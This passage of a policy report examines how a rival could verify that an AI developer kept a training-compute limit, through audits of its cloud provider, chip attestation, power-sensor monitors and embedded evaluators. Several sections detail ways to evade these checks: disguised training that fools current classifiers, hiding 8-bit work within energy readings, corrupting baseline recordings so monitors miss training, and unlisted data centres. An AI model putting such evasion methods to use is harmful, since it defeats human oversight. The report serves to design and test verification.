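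If the allegations are true, Delve's customers paid for reports that nobody had properly checked. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability themselves. B would be in a similar position if P's audit turned out to be worthless, because B would already have held back its own training. An examiner of P's statement should therefore collect the records directly from P's systems and write the conclusion without P's help.

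An audit can be bad even when its evidence is real. In the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated packages of home loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies for the ratings, and if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for lax ratings was years away.

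Scholl is criticising a proposal by Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. Under it, the government would set safety standards and license private auditors to certify AI developers against them. Auditors that failed to uphold the standards could lose their licences. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about payment, since an auditor that went easy on one client would risk its whole business. Scholl answers that the rating agencies also had government certification. The threat of losing a licence only deters bad work if the government notices it quickly and is willing to withdraw the licence.

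Legal liability could also help if it is large enough. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000. Cloud contracts don't offer much better protection. According to Cyprus Mail, the research firm Omdia studied 35 companies that sell "sovereign" AI services, which are supposedly under local control, and found that two thirds limited compensation for service failures to credits for more service. Credits with P are no use to B if it has lost six months to A. B would need a right to sue the examiner for negligence, and the examiner would probably insist on capping the damages.

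B has an advantage over the investors who relied on credit ratings because it can refuse to join the agreement unless it has a say in choosing P's examiner. Scholl observes that people who buy buildings want strict fire codes, but some buyers of AI may be happy with lax safety checks. B is more like the buyer of a building, because a lax examination would hurt it directly.

A, B and P could agree on a list of accounting firms and draw one at random each year. The developers could pay the fee from a common fund, and the contract could bar the chosen firm from selling other services to P. Scholl objects that under random selection, auditors would no longer compete to improve their methods. That would matter less for comparing invoices with chip counts and power readings than for testing whether a model is dangerous, where the methods are still immature.

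### Designing an examination of P's statement

P would make the claim and the examiner would give an opinion on it. One workable sequence is:

1. **Write a claim that the examiner can test.** P might state that it supplied A with 100,000 H100 chips at four listed sites from 1 January to 31 March 2027, and that all their work together came to less than 5×10²⁶ FLOP. This wording avoids the question of what counts as one run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguity about how to count computing creates loopholes. P and B must therefore agree in advance how to count 8-bit operations, chips supplied through subsidiaries, and a run that continues into April.

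2. **Decide how much error B can tolerate.** Accountants call an error material if it could change a reader's decision. A 10% error wouldn't matter if P had measured 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP, but it could if P had measured 4.8×10²⁶. The examiner can extend the earlier rule for missing readings and count anything unknown at its worst possible value.

3. **Count the chips.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. It considers this possible immediately, provided the inspectors get physical access. The examiner could also compare serial numbers with the chip maker's delivery records, which P doesn't control.

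4. **Match the records.** The examiner takes billing, power and network records from the systems that produce them rather than from P's summary. If P wanted to hide 10,000 of A's chips, it would have to change all of these records consistently, which would probably involve several departments.

5. **Ask for A's scheduler logs only if the total is too high.** The examiner would use them to divide the total among jobs, adding together any that may belong to the same run. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call the splitting or altering of work to avoid regulation "compute structuring" and explore how cloud providers could detect it.

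6. **Visit without warning.** Suppose the four sites contain 20 halls and P has put extra chips for A in one of them. An examiner who visits five halls at random each quarter has a 25% chance of finding the chips in any one quarter, and a 68% chance of finding them within a year.

7. **Count unanswered questions against P.** A US rule issued in November 2026 on Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad takes this approach. Under it, the government treats a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If P withheld the readings for one hall, the examiner would assume that every chip there had run at its peak for A.

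The examiner could then act as the reviewer in the permission drafted earlier. P and A would receive the details, and B would receive something like this:

> In the examiner's opinion, the H100 chips that P supplied to A at the four listed sites performed fewer than 5×10²⁶ operations between 1 January and 31 March 2027. This opinion does not cover computing that A obtained anywhere else.

### One quarter's records

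If the examiner visits the four sites and finds 110,000 H100s, but P's statement lists only 100,000 for A, the examiner has to find out what the other 10,000 were doing. The quarter has 2,160 hours, and all figures in this example are invented except the chip's peak speed.

| Chips found | Evidence for their use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 rented to A | Invoices, network records | 216.0 million |
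| 5,000 rented to other customers | Those customers' invoices, network records | 10.8 million |
| 4,000 spares, switched off | Repair records, power meters | 8.6 million |
| 1,000 unexplained | None | 2.2 million |
| **110,000 in total** | Physical count, serial numbers | **237.6 million** |

The power meters help confirm that the spares were off. The examiner couldn't rely on repair records alone, because P could label a working chip as a spare. Chips that are off use almost no electricity, but 4,000 busy chips would use about 8.6 million kWh in the quarter if each chip and its share of the surrounding computer drew 1 kW.

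The examiner next estimates the most that A could have computed. P has operation counts for 95% of the chip-hours that A rented, and they average 35% of the 16-bit peak. For the remaining 5%, and for the 1,000 unexplained chips, the examiner assumes constant use at the faster 8-bit peak:

| Part of the total | Chip-hours | Most that A could have computed |
|---|---|---|
| Work that P counted | 205.2 million | 2.56×10²⁶ FLOP |
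| Rented chips with no readings | 10.8 million | 0.77×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Unexplained chips | 2.2 million | 0.15×10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Total** | **218.2 million** | **3.48×10²⁶ FLOP** |

This is below the limit of 5×10²⁶, so the examiner can clear A without accounting for every chip or reading A's scheduler logs. A could have reached the limit only if the true figure for the counted work were almost 60% higher than the one P recorded, and an error that large would probably show up in the power readings.

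Suppose that P also runs a fifth building, which it rents through a subsidiary and leaves off the list. The building holds another 100,000 H100s, and A uses them for the whole quarter on one training run in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% of peak speed. That run uses 5.4×10²⁶ FLOP and breaks A's promise. Yet every number in the two tables stays the same, and the chip count, invoices, meters and network records still agree with one another, because they all come from the four listed sites. More surprise visits to those sites wouldn't reveal the run.

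An examiner who starts from P's list of buildings can confirm that the buildings exist, but can't tell whether the list is complete. To test that, the examiner should start from payment records. P must pay for chips, electricity and rent, and A presumably pays P for what it uses. The examiner could trace all of A's payments to P and its subsidiaries, check whether P bought more chips than it has at the listed sites, and privately interview the staff who install clusters.

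P and A could still disguise a payment, for instance by exchanging computing for shares. And if the fifth building belonged to a different company, P's accounts would contain no trace of it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI agreements between rival states, leaves unknown data centres out of scope and describes them as an important problem that probably needs political rather than technical solutions. A building with 100,000 busy H100s would at least be hard to hide physically, since on the example's figures it would draw about 100 MW. (Independent power sensors, which the next section discusses, could help to check the sites that the examiner does know about.)

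### Auditing the developer's own log

In the proposal Dean and Larsen published on 17 November 2026, the auditor would check the developer's own log instead of P's statement. They also have a different aim, which is for developers to shift computing away from work that makes AI more capable rather than to keep each run below a limit. In their example, a developer cuts the share of its computing that goes to such work from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

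AI and human reviewers would decide which logged jobs were for improving capabilities. The table shows what the log would contain and whether a cloud provider normally has the same information.

| Field in the developer's log | Could P supply it? |
|---|---|
| Chip type, chip-hours and time | Yes |
| Employee or customer account responsible for the job | No, if A runs its own scheduler |
| Model used | No |
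| Code and datasets, or the amount of text processed | No |
| Transcripts of the model's use, unless the user has a no-retention agreement | No |
| Whether the output of an inference job feeds into training | No |
| Other jobs and AI agents that a job started | No, if A runs its own scheduler |

P lacks the fields needed to settle its hardest cases, such as the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen propose that A log those answers as internal inference and record whether they were used in training.

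The developer would publish its figures every two weeks or so. Each disclosure would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects the developer had classified as not improving capabilities. The developer would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked, so it couldn't show only its most innocent work. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that developers publish under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures, where false statements are riskier for a company.

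Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because developers would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result.

Whether a 6% error would be small enough for B depends on how much computing A has. If the error is 6% of everything A uses, then for 100,000 H100s it is at most about 4.6×10²⁵ FLOP a quarter in 16-bit arithmetic, less than a tenth of A's limit. At a site the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle, 6% of the 16-bit maximum would be about 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer with two such sites could in theory hide a run of more than 5×10²⁶ FLOP within the error. A 6% error would matter much less in an agreement about how developers divide their computing, because a change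 from 66% to 20% is far larger than the error.

The proposal would give B better information than P's statement would, but A would give up more privacy. A fortnightly public breakdown would reveal much more about A's plans than a quarterly yes or no, which would make the competition-law problem worse. The auditor would also need to see A's code and staff records. A could still falsify its log, and comparing the log with P's records, as suggested earlier, could reveal missing chip-hours but not misclassified jobs.

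AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out an earlier scheme of this kind. The US government would require developers to use at least, say, 70% of their computing power for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would have the same access as a privileged employee. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research. They would gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety research, since competitors could read the results too.

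The AI Futures Project adds that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the figures if penalties were sufficiently harsh. That is optimistic for a large company where few people know how all the chips are used, but interviews could reveal things that no log contains, such as an unlisted building.

### Overseers in chip-export deals

Some data centres already accept an outside overseer as a condition of receiving American AI chips. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs its supercomputer, Shaheen III, under a US export licence, with a "third-party security consultant" approved by the US Department of Commerce. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal presents this as a model for future deals in *Verifying the Stack* (2026). It wants operators to build checks into a system from the start, including screening users before they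 get access and approving them for specific projects, so that the system continuously produces evidence of compliance.

This oversight is closer than a SOC 2 report to what B needs, because the consultant checks who uses the chips and for what purpose. KAUST also has a strong reason to cooperate, since it could lose access to the chips. P wouldn't face a comparable penalty from B.

Alvarez & Marsal has a stake in the idea. It discloses that it is the consultant for Shaheen III, and that its team, while at another firm, helped design the system at its other main example, the Emirati company G42. It asks readers to take this into account. It also acknowledges that both projects had unusual advantages, such as support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences, so their success doesn't show that ordinary data centres could do the same. Neither project had to prove that a customer's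 training runs stayed below a limit.

The paper proposes a full third-party overseer for very large projects and lighter requirements for smaller or less risky ones. Accountants have a similar scale. In an examination, they gather enough evidence to say that a claim is correct. In a review, they do less work and say only that they found no reason to think it wrong. They may also carry out agreed checks and report the results without giving an opinion.

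P could match the level of audit to the size of the customer. About 32,000 H100s would fall just short of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter, even running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. If a developer had fewer chips than that across all its suppliers, an accountant could just check the invoices and count the chips. A has three times that many, so B should insist on a full examination.

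## Can hardware and outside sensors replace trust in the provider?

An examiner can compare P's records with one another, but P owns the meters that produce them. B would depend less on P if the chips signed their own readings or if someone else owned the meters. Chips can already sign some facts about themselves, and researchers tested outside sensors in autumn 2026. Neither method can yet give B a reliable total for A's cluster.

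### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation relies on a pair of keys. The chip signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. B could check which software one of A's chips had loaded like this:

1. **The chip maker installs the key.** It fixes the private key in the hardware during manufacture, where ordinary software can't read it. It also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
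2. **The chip measures its software.** As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
3. **B requests a report.** B includes a random number in its request, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
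4. **The chip signs the report,** which contains the hashes and B's random number.
5. **B checks the report.** B uses the maker's certificate to check the signature, makes sure that the maker hasn't withdrawn the certificate, and compares the hashes with those of software that B has approved.

If everything matches, B knows that a genuine chip loaded approved software. If that software was an agreed metering program, B would still need to know that it counted correctly and received accurate readings.

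No such program is ready. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that checks based on a chip's own telemetry need monitoring firmware whose identity can be verified and a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors. Neither exists yet. For now, B could learn which firmware, and perhaps which program, one of A's machines had loaded, but not how much work the program did, because a training program's hash is the same whether A runs it for ten minutes or ninety days.

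Even with a working meter on each chip, B would need readings from all 100,000 chips for the whole quarter, and counters that A couldn't reset by restarting a machine. B would still need the examiner to count the hardware, because remote attestation gives no information about chips that nobody queries.

The signatures can be trusted only while the keys stay secret. In the TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, researchers with physical access to a server tapped its memory and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign such reports. P has the same access to every server in its buildings. Someone could also forge reports by breaking the mathematics behind the signatures. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. A key fixed in a chip may be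 harder to replace than one stored in software.

### Who controls the root of trust?

The root of trust is the part of the system that B has to accept without a further check. It includes the chip's key, the first code the chip runs, and the company that vouches for both.

If A rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft, B relies mainly on Nvidia, which has offered remote attestation on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The GPU's signed report doesn't cover the server's main processor, which often comes from Intel or AMD, so B may have to trust that company too. But Microsoft couldn't produce a valid signature for a false report unless it obtained a signing key or found a flaw in the hardware.

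If A rents TPUs from Google, it is using chips that Google designs, with firmware Google controls, in a building Google runs. Google would presumably certify the keys as well. B would therefore still have to trust Google when relying on a signed report from a TPU, though A and Google's own technicians would find the report hard to alter. The report would protect B from a dishonest employee, but not from a decision by Google's management to falsify it. Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia chips raise the same problem.

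Remote attestation would do least to reduce B's dependence on a provider with its own models when the chips are Trainium or TPUs. This matters a great deal for Anthropic, which relies on both.

Nvidia has conflicts of interest too. It sells chips to most frontier developers, has invested in some of them, and earns more when they expand their clusters. But it has less reason than Google to favour one laboratory over another, and a false signature for one customer could damage its business with all of them.

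Providers could make their own chips more credible by letting outsiders examine them. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have worked together on Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that anyone can check for flaws. B would still need evidence that the factory had followed the design. An independent laboratory could inspect chips taken at random from A's cluster, and a body that B trusted could supervise the installation of the keys. Both would be much easier to arrange before P built the cluster.

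### When P can't see the work

A trusted execution environment protects the customer through remote attestation, in which the chip proves that it is running in a protected mode. The customer then sends encrypted code and data, which the chip decrypts only inside the protected area. The provider operates the machine but shouldn't be able to read the customer's model.

This also makes P less able to vouch for A. P can still count the chips and measure the power and network traffic, but it may lose more detailed readings. Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in its full protected mode because they could leak information about the work. Those counters were P's best way to show that A had averaged only 35% of peak speed. Without them, P might have only the theoretical maximum of 7.7×10²⁶ FLOP, which is too high to clear A.

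A could fill the gap by running the agreed metering program inside the protected area and having the chip sign the result. B would then rely on the chip maker and the program, and P would only have to confirm how many chips A had. A might prefer this because P would learn less about A's plans.

### Can an outside sensor tell whether A is training?

Computing uses electricity, which a sensor on a power cable can measure without the chip's keys or software. The sensor's owner receives the reading directly, so A could change it only by changing what the chip does or by interfering with the sensor or the wiring.

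In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran one of 17 open AI models or one of 25 other workloads, including sitting idle. Their classifier sorted training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

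Training was easiest to recognise by a brief fall in current during the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights. The current falls because memory speed limits this step, which inference does not include.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so hiding training this way would be expensive.

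These measurements come from one chip running models with at most 21 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens when thousands of chips work together. The classifier lost little accuracy when it used only one reading in every 256, or about 39,000 a second. Even at that rate, one probe on each of A's 100,000 chips would produce 3.9 billion readings a second, and the sensors would have to analyse most of them on the spot.

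A meter on a building's power supply would need far less equipment. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for the regular rise and fall that training causes in a data centre's total power use. This rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so looking for a single frequency doesn't work well. Their detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces. It measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece, then looks for a strong rhythm whose frequency changes only gradually between pieces.

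In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% after it drifted slightly. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

The researchers took their model of training from published work, but they built the inference model themselves and hadn't checked it against real readings. If real inference has a stronger rhythm than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could be much higher. Each simulated data centre also had one job that used 90% of the power for AI work, while A might divide its cluster among several large jobs.

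They did measure one burden of hiding a training run, the extra computation it takes. They trained a 30-million-parameter language model on a single A100, using the two disguises that worked best in the simulations. To reach the same result as undisguised training, one disguise needed 93% more computation and the other 267% more. We can't infer from such a small model how much extra computation a frontier model would need.

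A large battery between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm of the chips' power use, and a data centre may have one anyway to avoid disturbing the grid. The meter would then have to go between the battery and the chips, or a second meter would have to measure the battery.

Like P's own classifier, this detector couldn't show whether A had kept its promise. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it would also detect smaller runs that an agreement allowed. It would be much more useful for checking a complete pause, under which any large training run would be a violation.

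### How much computation could the power reading miss?

Kimpson and colleagues' study of hidden computation shows that power measurements are a poor substitute for operation counters if A is trying to deceive. This weakens the earlier suggestion that P might use power when it can't read the counters.

Suppose that A declares some of its work and hides the rest. A meter records the energy that both use, plus the overhead that the equipment needs even when it isn't computing:

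energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

A perfect meter measures total energy but not the energy each operation used, which depends on the precision, the numbers involved, where the chip stores them, and the chip's clock speed and voltage. On A100 chips, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51.

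Whoever checks the meter has to accept a reading that honest but energy-hungry work could have produced. If A did the declared work more efficiently, it could spend the difference on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + difference in overhead] ÷ 0.51

Each declared operation thus leaves enough energy for about two hidden ones, but the chip must also have time to do them. The worst case comes when declared work takes up about 42% of the chip's capacity. In the remaining 58% of the time, the chip could do 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit speed, so the hidden work could reach 1.16 times what the chip could have done at 16 bits in the whole period.

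That figure is an upper bound, because it assumes every uncertainty favours the cheater. In tests on an actual A100, the researchers hid work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy use above that of an honest run.

If the upper bound also held for A's H100s, A could hide up to 8.9×10²⁶ FLOP, well above the limit of 5×10²⁶. The researchers reduced the bound to 5.9% of capacity by adding checks and assumptions. For A, this would be about 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit. But the verifier would have to repeat the declared work on its own hardware, know the clock speed of A's chips and where they stored data, and assume that the hidden work resembled one of two types that the researchers had measured.

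No independent way to read the clock is ready for use. Without one, repeating the declared work would still leave a bound of roughly 100% of capacity. The energy readings also came from the chip's own sensor, not an outside meter, and the calculation hasn't been extended to a cluster. The percentages therefore can't support a real statement about A.

### Checking work against a declaration

A verifier could ask A to declare its work in advance, then check for anything that doesn't match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November. The verifier records the chip's supply current during permitted work and trains a program to recognise those recordings. The program then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. It needs no examples of cheating, so it might also catch a disguise nobody anticipated.

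Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 scored episodes in which he mixed training with permitted inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

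One alarm in 8.8 hours is impressive for a single chip, but at the same rate across A's cluster, the reviewer would get about 11,000 alarms an hour. Combining readings from neighbouring chips might reduce that number, but Kimpson didn't test this. The chip was also idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. A frontier developer's users would put far more varied demands on it.

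The method depends on honest and complete recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle. That is a nuisance, but the verifier would notice it. Corrupt recordings were more dangerous. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem.

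Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and occasionally run known training to test the monitor. Recordings from a single session didn't work well for other days, and in one check the program flagged 29% of the same permitted work.

A's agreement poses a more basic problem, because the recordings would have to include the training it allows. A forbidden run might look much like a permitted one but last longer. In one of Kimpson's tests, the program missed every full training run once similar training made up 7% of the data used to teach it what was normal.

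The method is better suited to checking a promise to run only inference than a promise to limit training. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only agreements. Limits on training are arguably harder to check, as Lui says, but they would let some training continue. Developers that would accept a limit on the size of training runs might refuse to stop training completely, even if a complete pause is easier to check.

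### Who is building the devices?

Amodo Design hosted the H200 for both single-chip studies and runs Side Channel Cloud, which provides GPUs fitted with sensors for security research. Lui lists Amodo among the groups developing checks for inference-only agreements. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

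In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Topics included protected chip environments, analogue sensors and repeating a developer's computations.

But these tools are still some way from use in a hyperscaler's building. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an outside meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. David (in Somerville), who doesn't claim to be an expert, judges in a December 2026 post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require data centres to shut down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they did. Better tools could allow them to reopen for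 permitted work.

### Installing and guarding sensors in P's building

The sensor studies assume that the verifier owns the meter and that the operator can't tamper with it, but they don't name an organisation to act as verifier. In the agreement between A and B, the independent reviewer would be the natural owner of the meter.

P's electricians would probably have to fit the sensors, since P is unlikely to let outsiders work alone on live equipment. The reviewer could watch them, seal each sensor and put cameras nearby. Clamp-on meters wouldn't require cutting a cable. A few meters on the main supply would be fairly easy to guard, but probes on individual chips would sit inside the machines, where P's technicians would disturb them whenever they replaced a part. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

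A would have reason to worry about the sensors too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights (its internal numbers). A detailed power trace could give B far more than a yes-or-no answer. The readings should therefore stay inside the building, where an agreed program would analyse them and send the reviewer only the result. The reviewer could use remote attestation, with keys from a company other than P, to check that the sensor's computer was running that program.

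The studies mostly treat the operator as one party, but in a cloud, A controls the software and P controls the building. A sensor could help catch A if P cooperated with the reviewer. If P worked with A instead, P could move A's work to a hall without meters or connect the chips to a power supply that the reviewer didn't know about.

P would therefore still have to supply:

- a complete list of the chips assigned to A, including changes during the quarter
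- wiring plans showing every cable, generator and battery that could power them
- access for the people who install and inspect the sensors
- repair records, so that the reviewer can tell a failed chip from one that P has moved
- network records, which the reviewer needs to work out which chips shared a job
- time on the machines for supervised recordings and tests.

The reviewer could check some of this by following cables and switching off circuits to see which machines stopped. P would resist frequent shutdown tests in a working cluster, because an interruption could set A's training back by hours. If P left one power supply off the plans, A could train on the chips connected to that supply, and the sensors on the other supplies would still give correct readings.

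## Would rival developers accept such a statement, and from whom instead?

Even with sensors and signed reports, B would have to trust P to some extent. Developers already entrust competitors' clouds with the weights of finished models, which are among their most valuable assets. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude in the data centers of rivals such as Amazon and Google.

### Keeping A's secrets and telling B the truth

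A has good reasons to trust P with its weights. A can enforce a contract and encrypt the weights, and P would lose other customers if it stole from one. These safeguards don't help B much. B has no contract with P by default, and encrypting A's weights doesn't stop P from writing a false report. P's other customers may not care if that report was too favorable to A.

A also chose its own provider, P. A developer that meant to cheat would look for a provider known for lenient reports, so B shouldn't treat A's confidence in P as a reason to trust P.

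Even A's trust in P's discretion has limits. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has begun requiring staff to train and run especially sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access. Developers may rent from rivals mainly because they can't get enough chips anywhere else.

B is in a better position if it is also P's customer. Microsoft, for example, supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft cleared Anthropic, OpenAI could believe it fairly readily, because Microsoft has a much larger stake in OpenAI and little reason to make Anthropic look good. Anthropic would have less reason to believe a Microsoft report that cleared OpenAI, but it could at least complain as a large customer, which a complete outsider couldn't do.

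### What AI companies have proposed since July 2026

In July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the US government's role. Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on governments to "pace" development.

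In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to that letter. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they recommend preparing for it. One recommendation is to speed up work on verification technology for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties", a fair description of A and B.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to **embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Associated Press reported that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

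At the end of that month, the main developers signed a one-page White House accord. In it, President Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies returned to the subject on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a US law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Finally, the authorities could stop a developer from training or deploying a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

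OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation around the same time (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

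None of these proposals, as published or reported, would have a cloud provider vouch for a customer. The closest is a bill that Amodei supports, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. That bill would help find chips, but it concerns exports rather than what American developers do with the chips they rent.

One likely reason is that most of the proposals concern how developers build and use models, and a provider can see little of that. The table compares P with an evaluator embedded at A. The first four rows come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements, and the last is A's promise to B.

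| Promise or proposed rule | What P could see | What an embedded evaluator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pre-training by six weeks | Whether a very large group of chips began working together on P's machines | Whether A had started the run |
| Wait before using a new model to develop the next | Almost nothing, since P doesn't know which model is running | Which model A's researchers used, and for what |
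| Assess risks before training or internal use | Nothing | The assessment and the decisions that followed |
| Keep AI within a set distance of human ability | Nothing | Test results |
| Keep each run below 5×10²⁶ FLOP | The total on P's machines | How A divided that total among jobs |

Anthropic is already testing a shorter version of the second rule. According to Mynavi News, for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research during that time. P's readings could look the same for either kind of research.

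David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large developers could afford the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but companies with many small models couldn't. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. They presumably mean federal laws, since California's governor had signed two bills in September on private bodies that would check AI companies.

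### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had moved into its offices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

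Their terms are unusually generous for an outside reviewer. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic may remove only passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

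The team can't normally see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. METR prevents its researchers who work on other Anthropic projects from seeing the embedded team's work, to limit leaks in the other direction.

B would want a more specific check from such a team, one that finds every large job A ran and confirms that none reached the limit. Supplier contracts and payment records would be the best way to find a cluster that A had left off its list, though a risk-assessment team may not need them. Clubic also reports that Anthropic keeps details of its computing power from the public as trade secrets. The agreement between A and B would therefore have to give the evaluators access to the contracts and payment records and let them disclose a yes-or-no answer.

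Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Checking one limit on computing still requires complete records, but it is a much narrower job than checking an entire company's safety, so Krell's objection is weaker here.

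METR would struggle to repeat the arrangement at every frontier developer. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and placing six at each of six developers would take at least 36 of them. Money is less of an obstacle than it was. METR said in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that few people have the skills to audit AI. This is a reason to want P's records as well, because an ordinary accountant can compare invoices with power readings, which would leave the scarce AI specialists to examine the jobs that the totals can't explain.

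### The dispute at OpenAI

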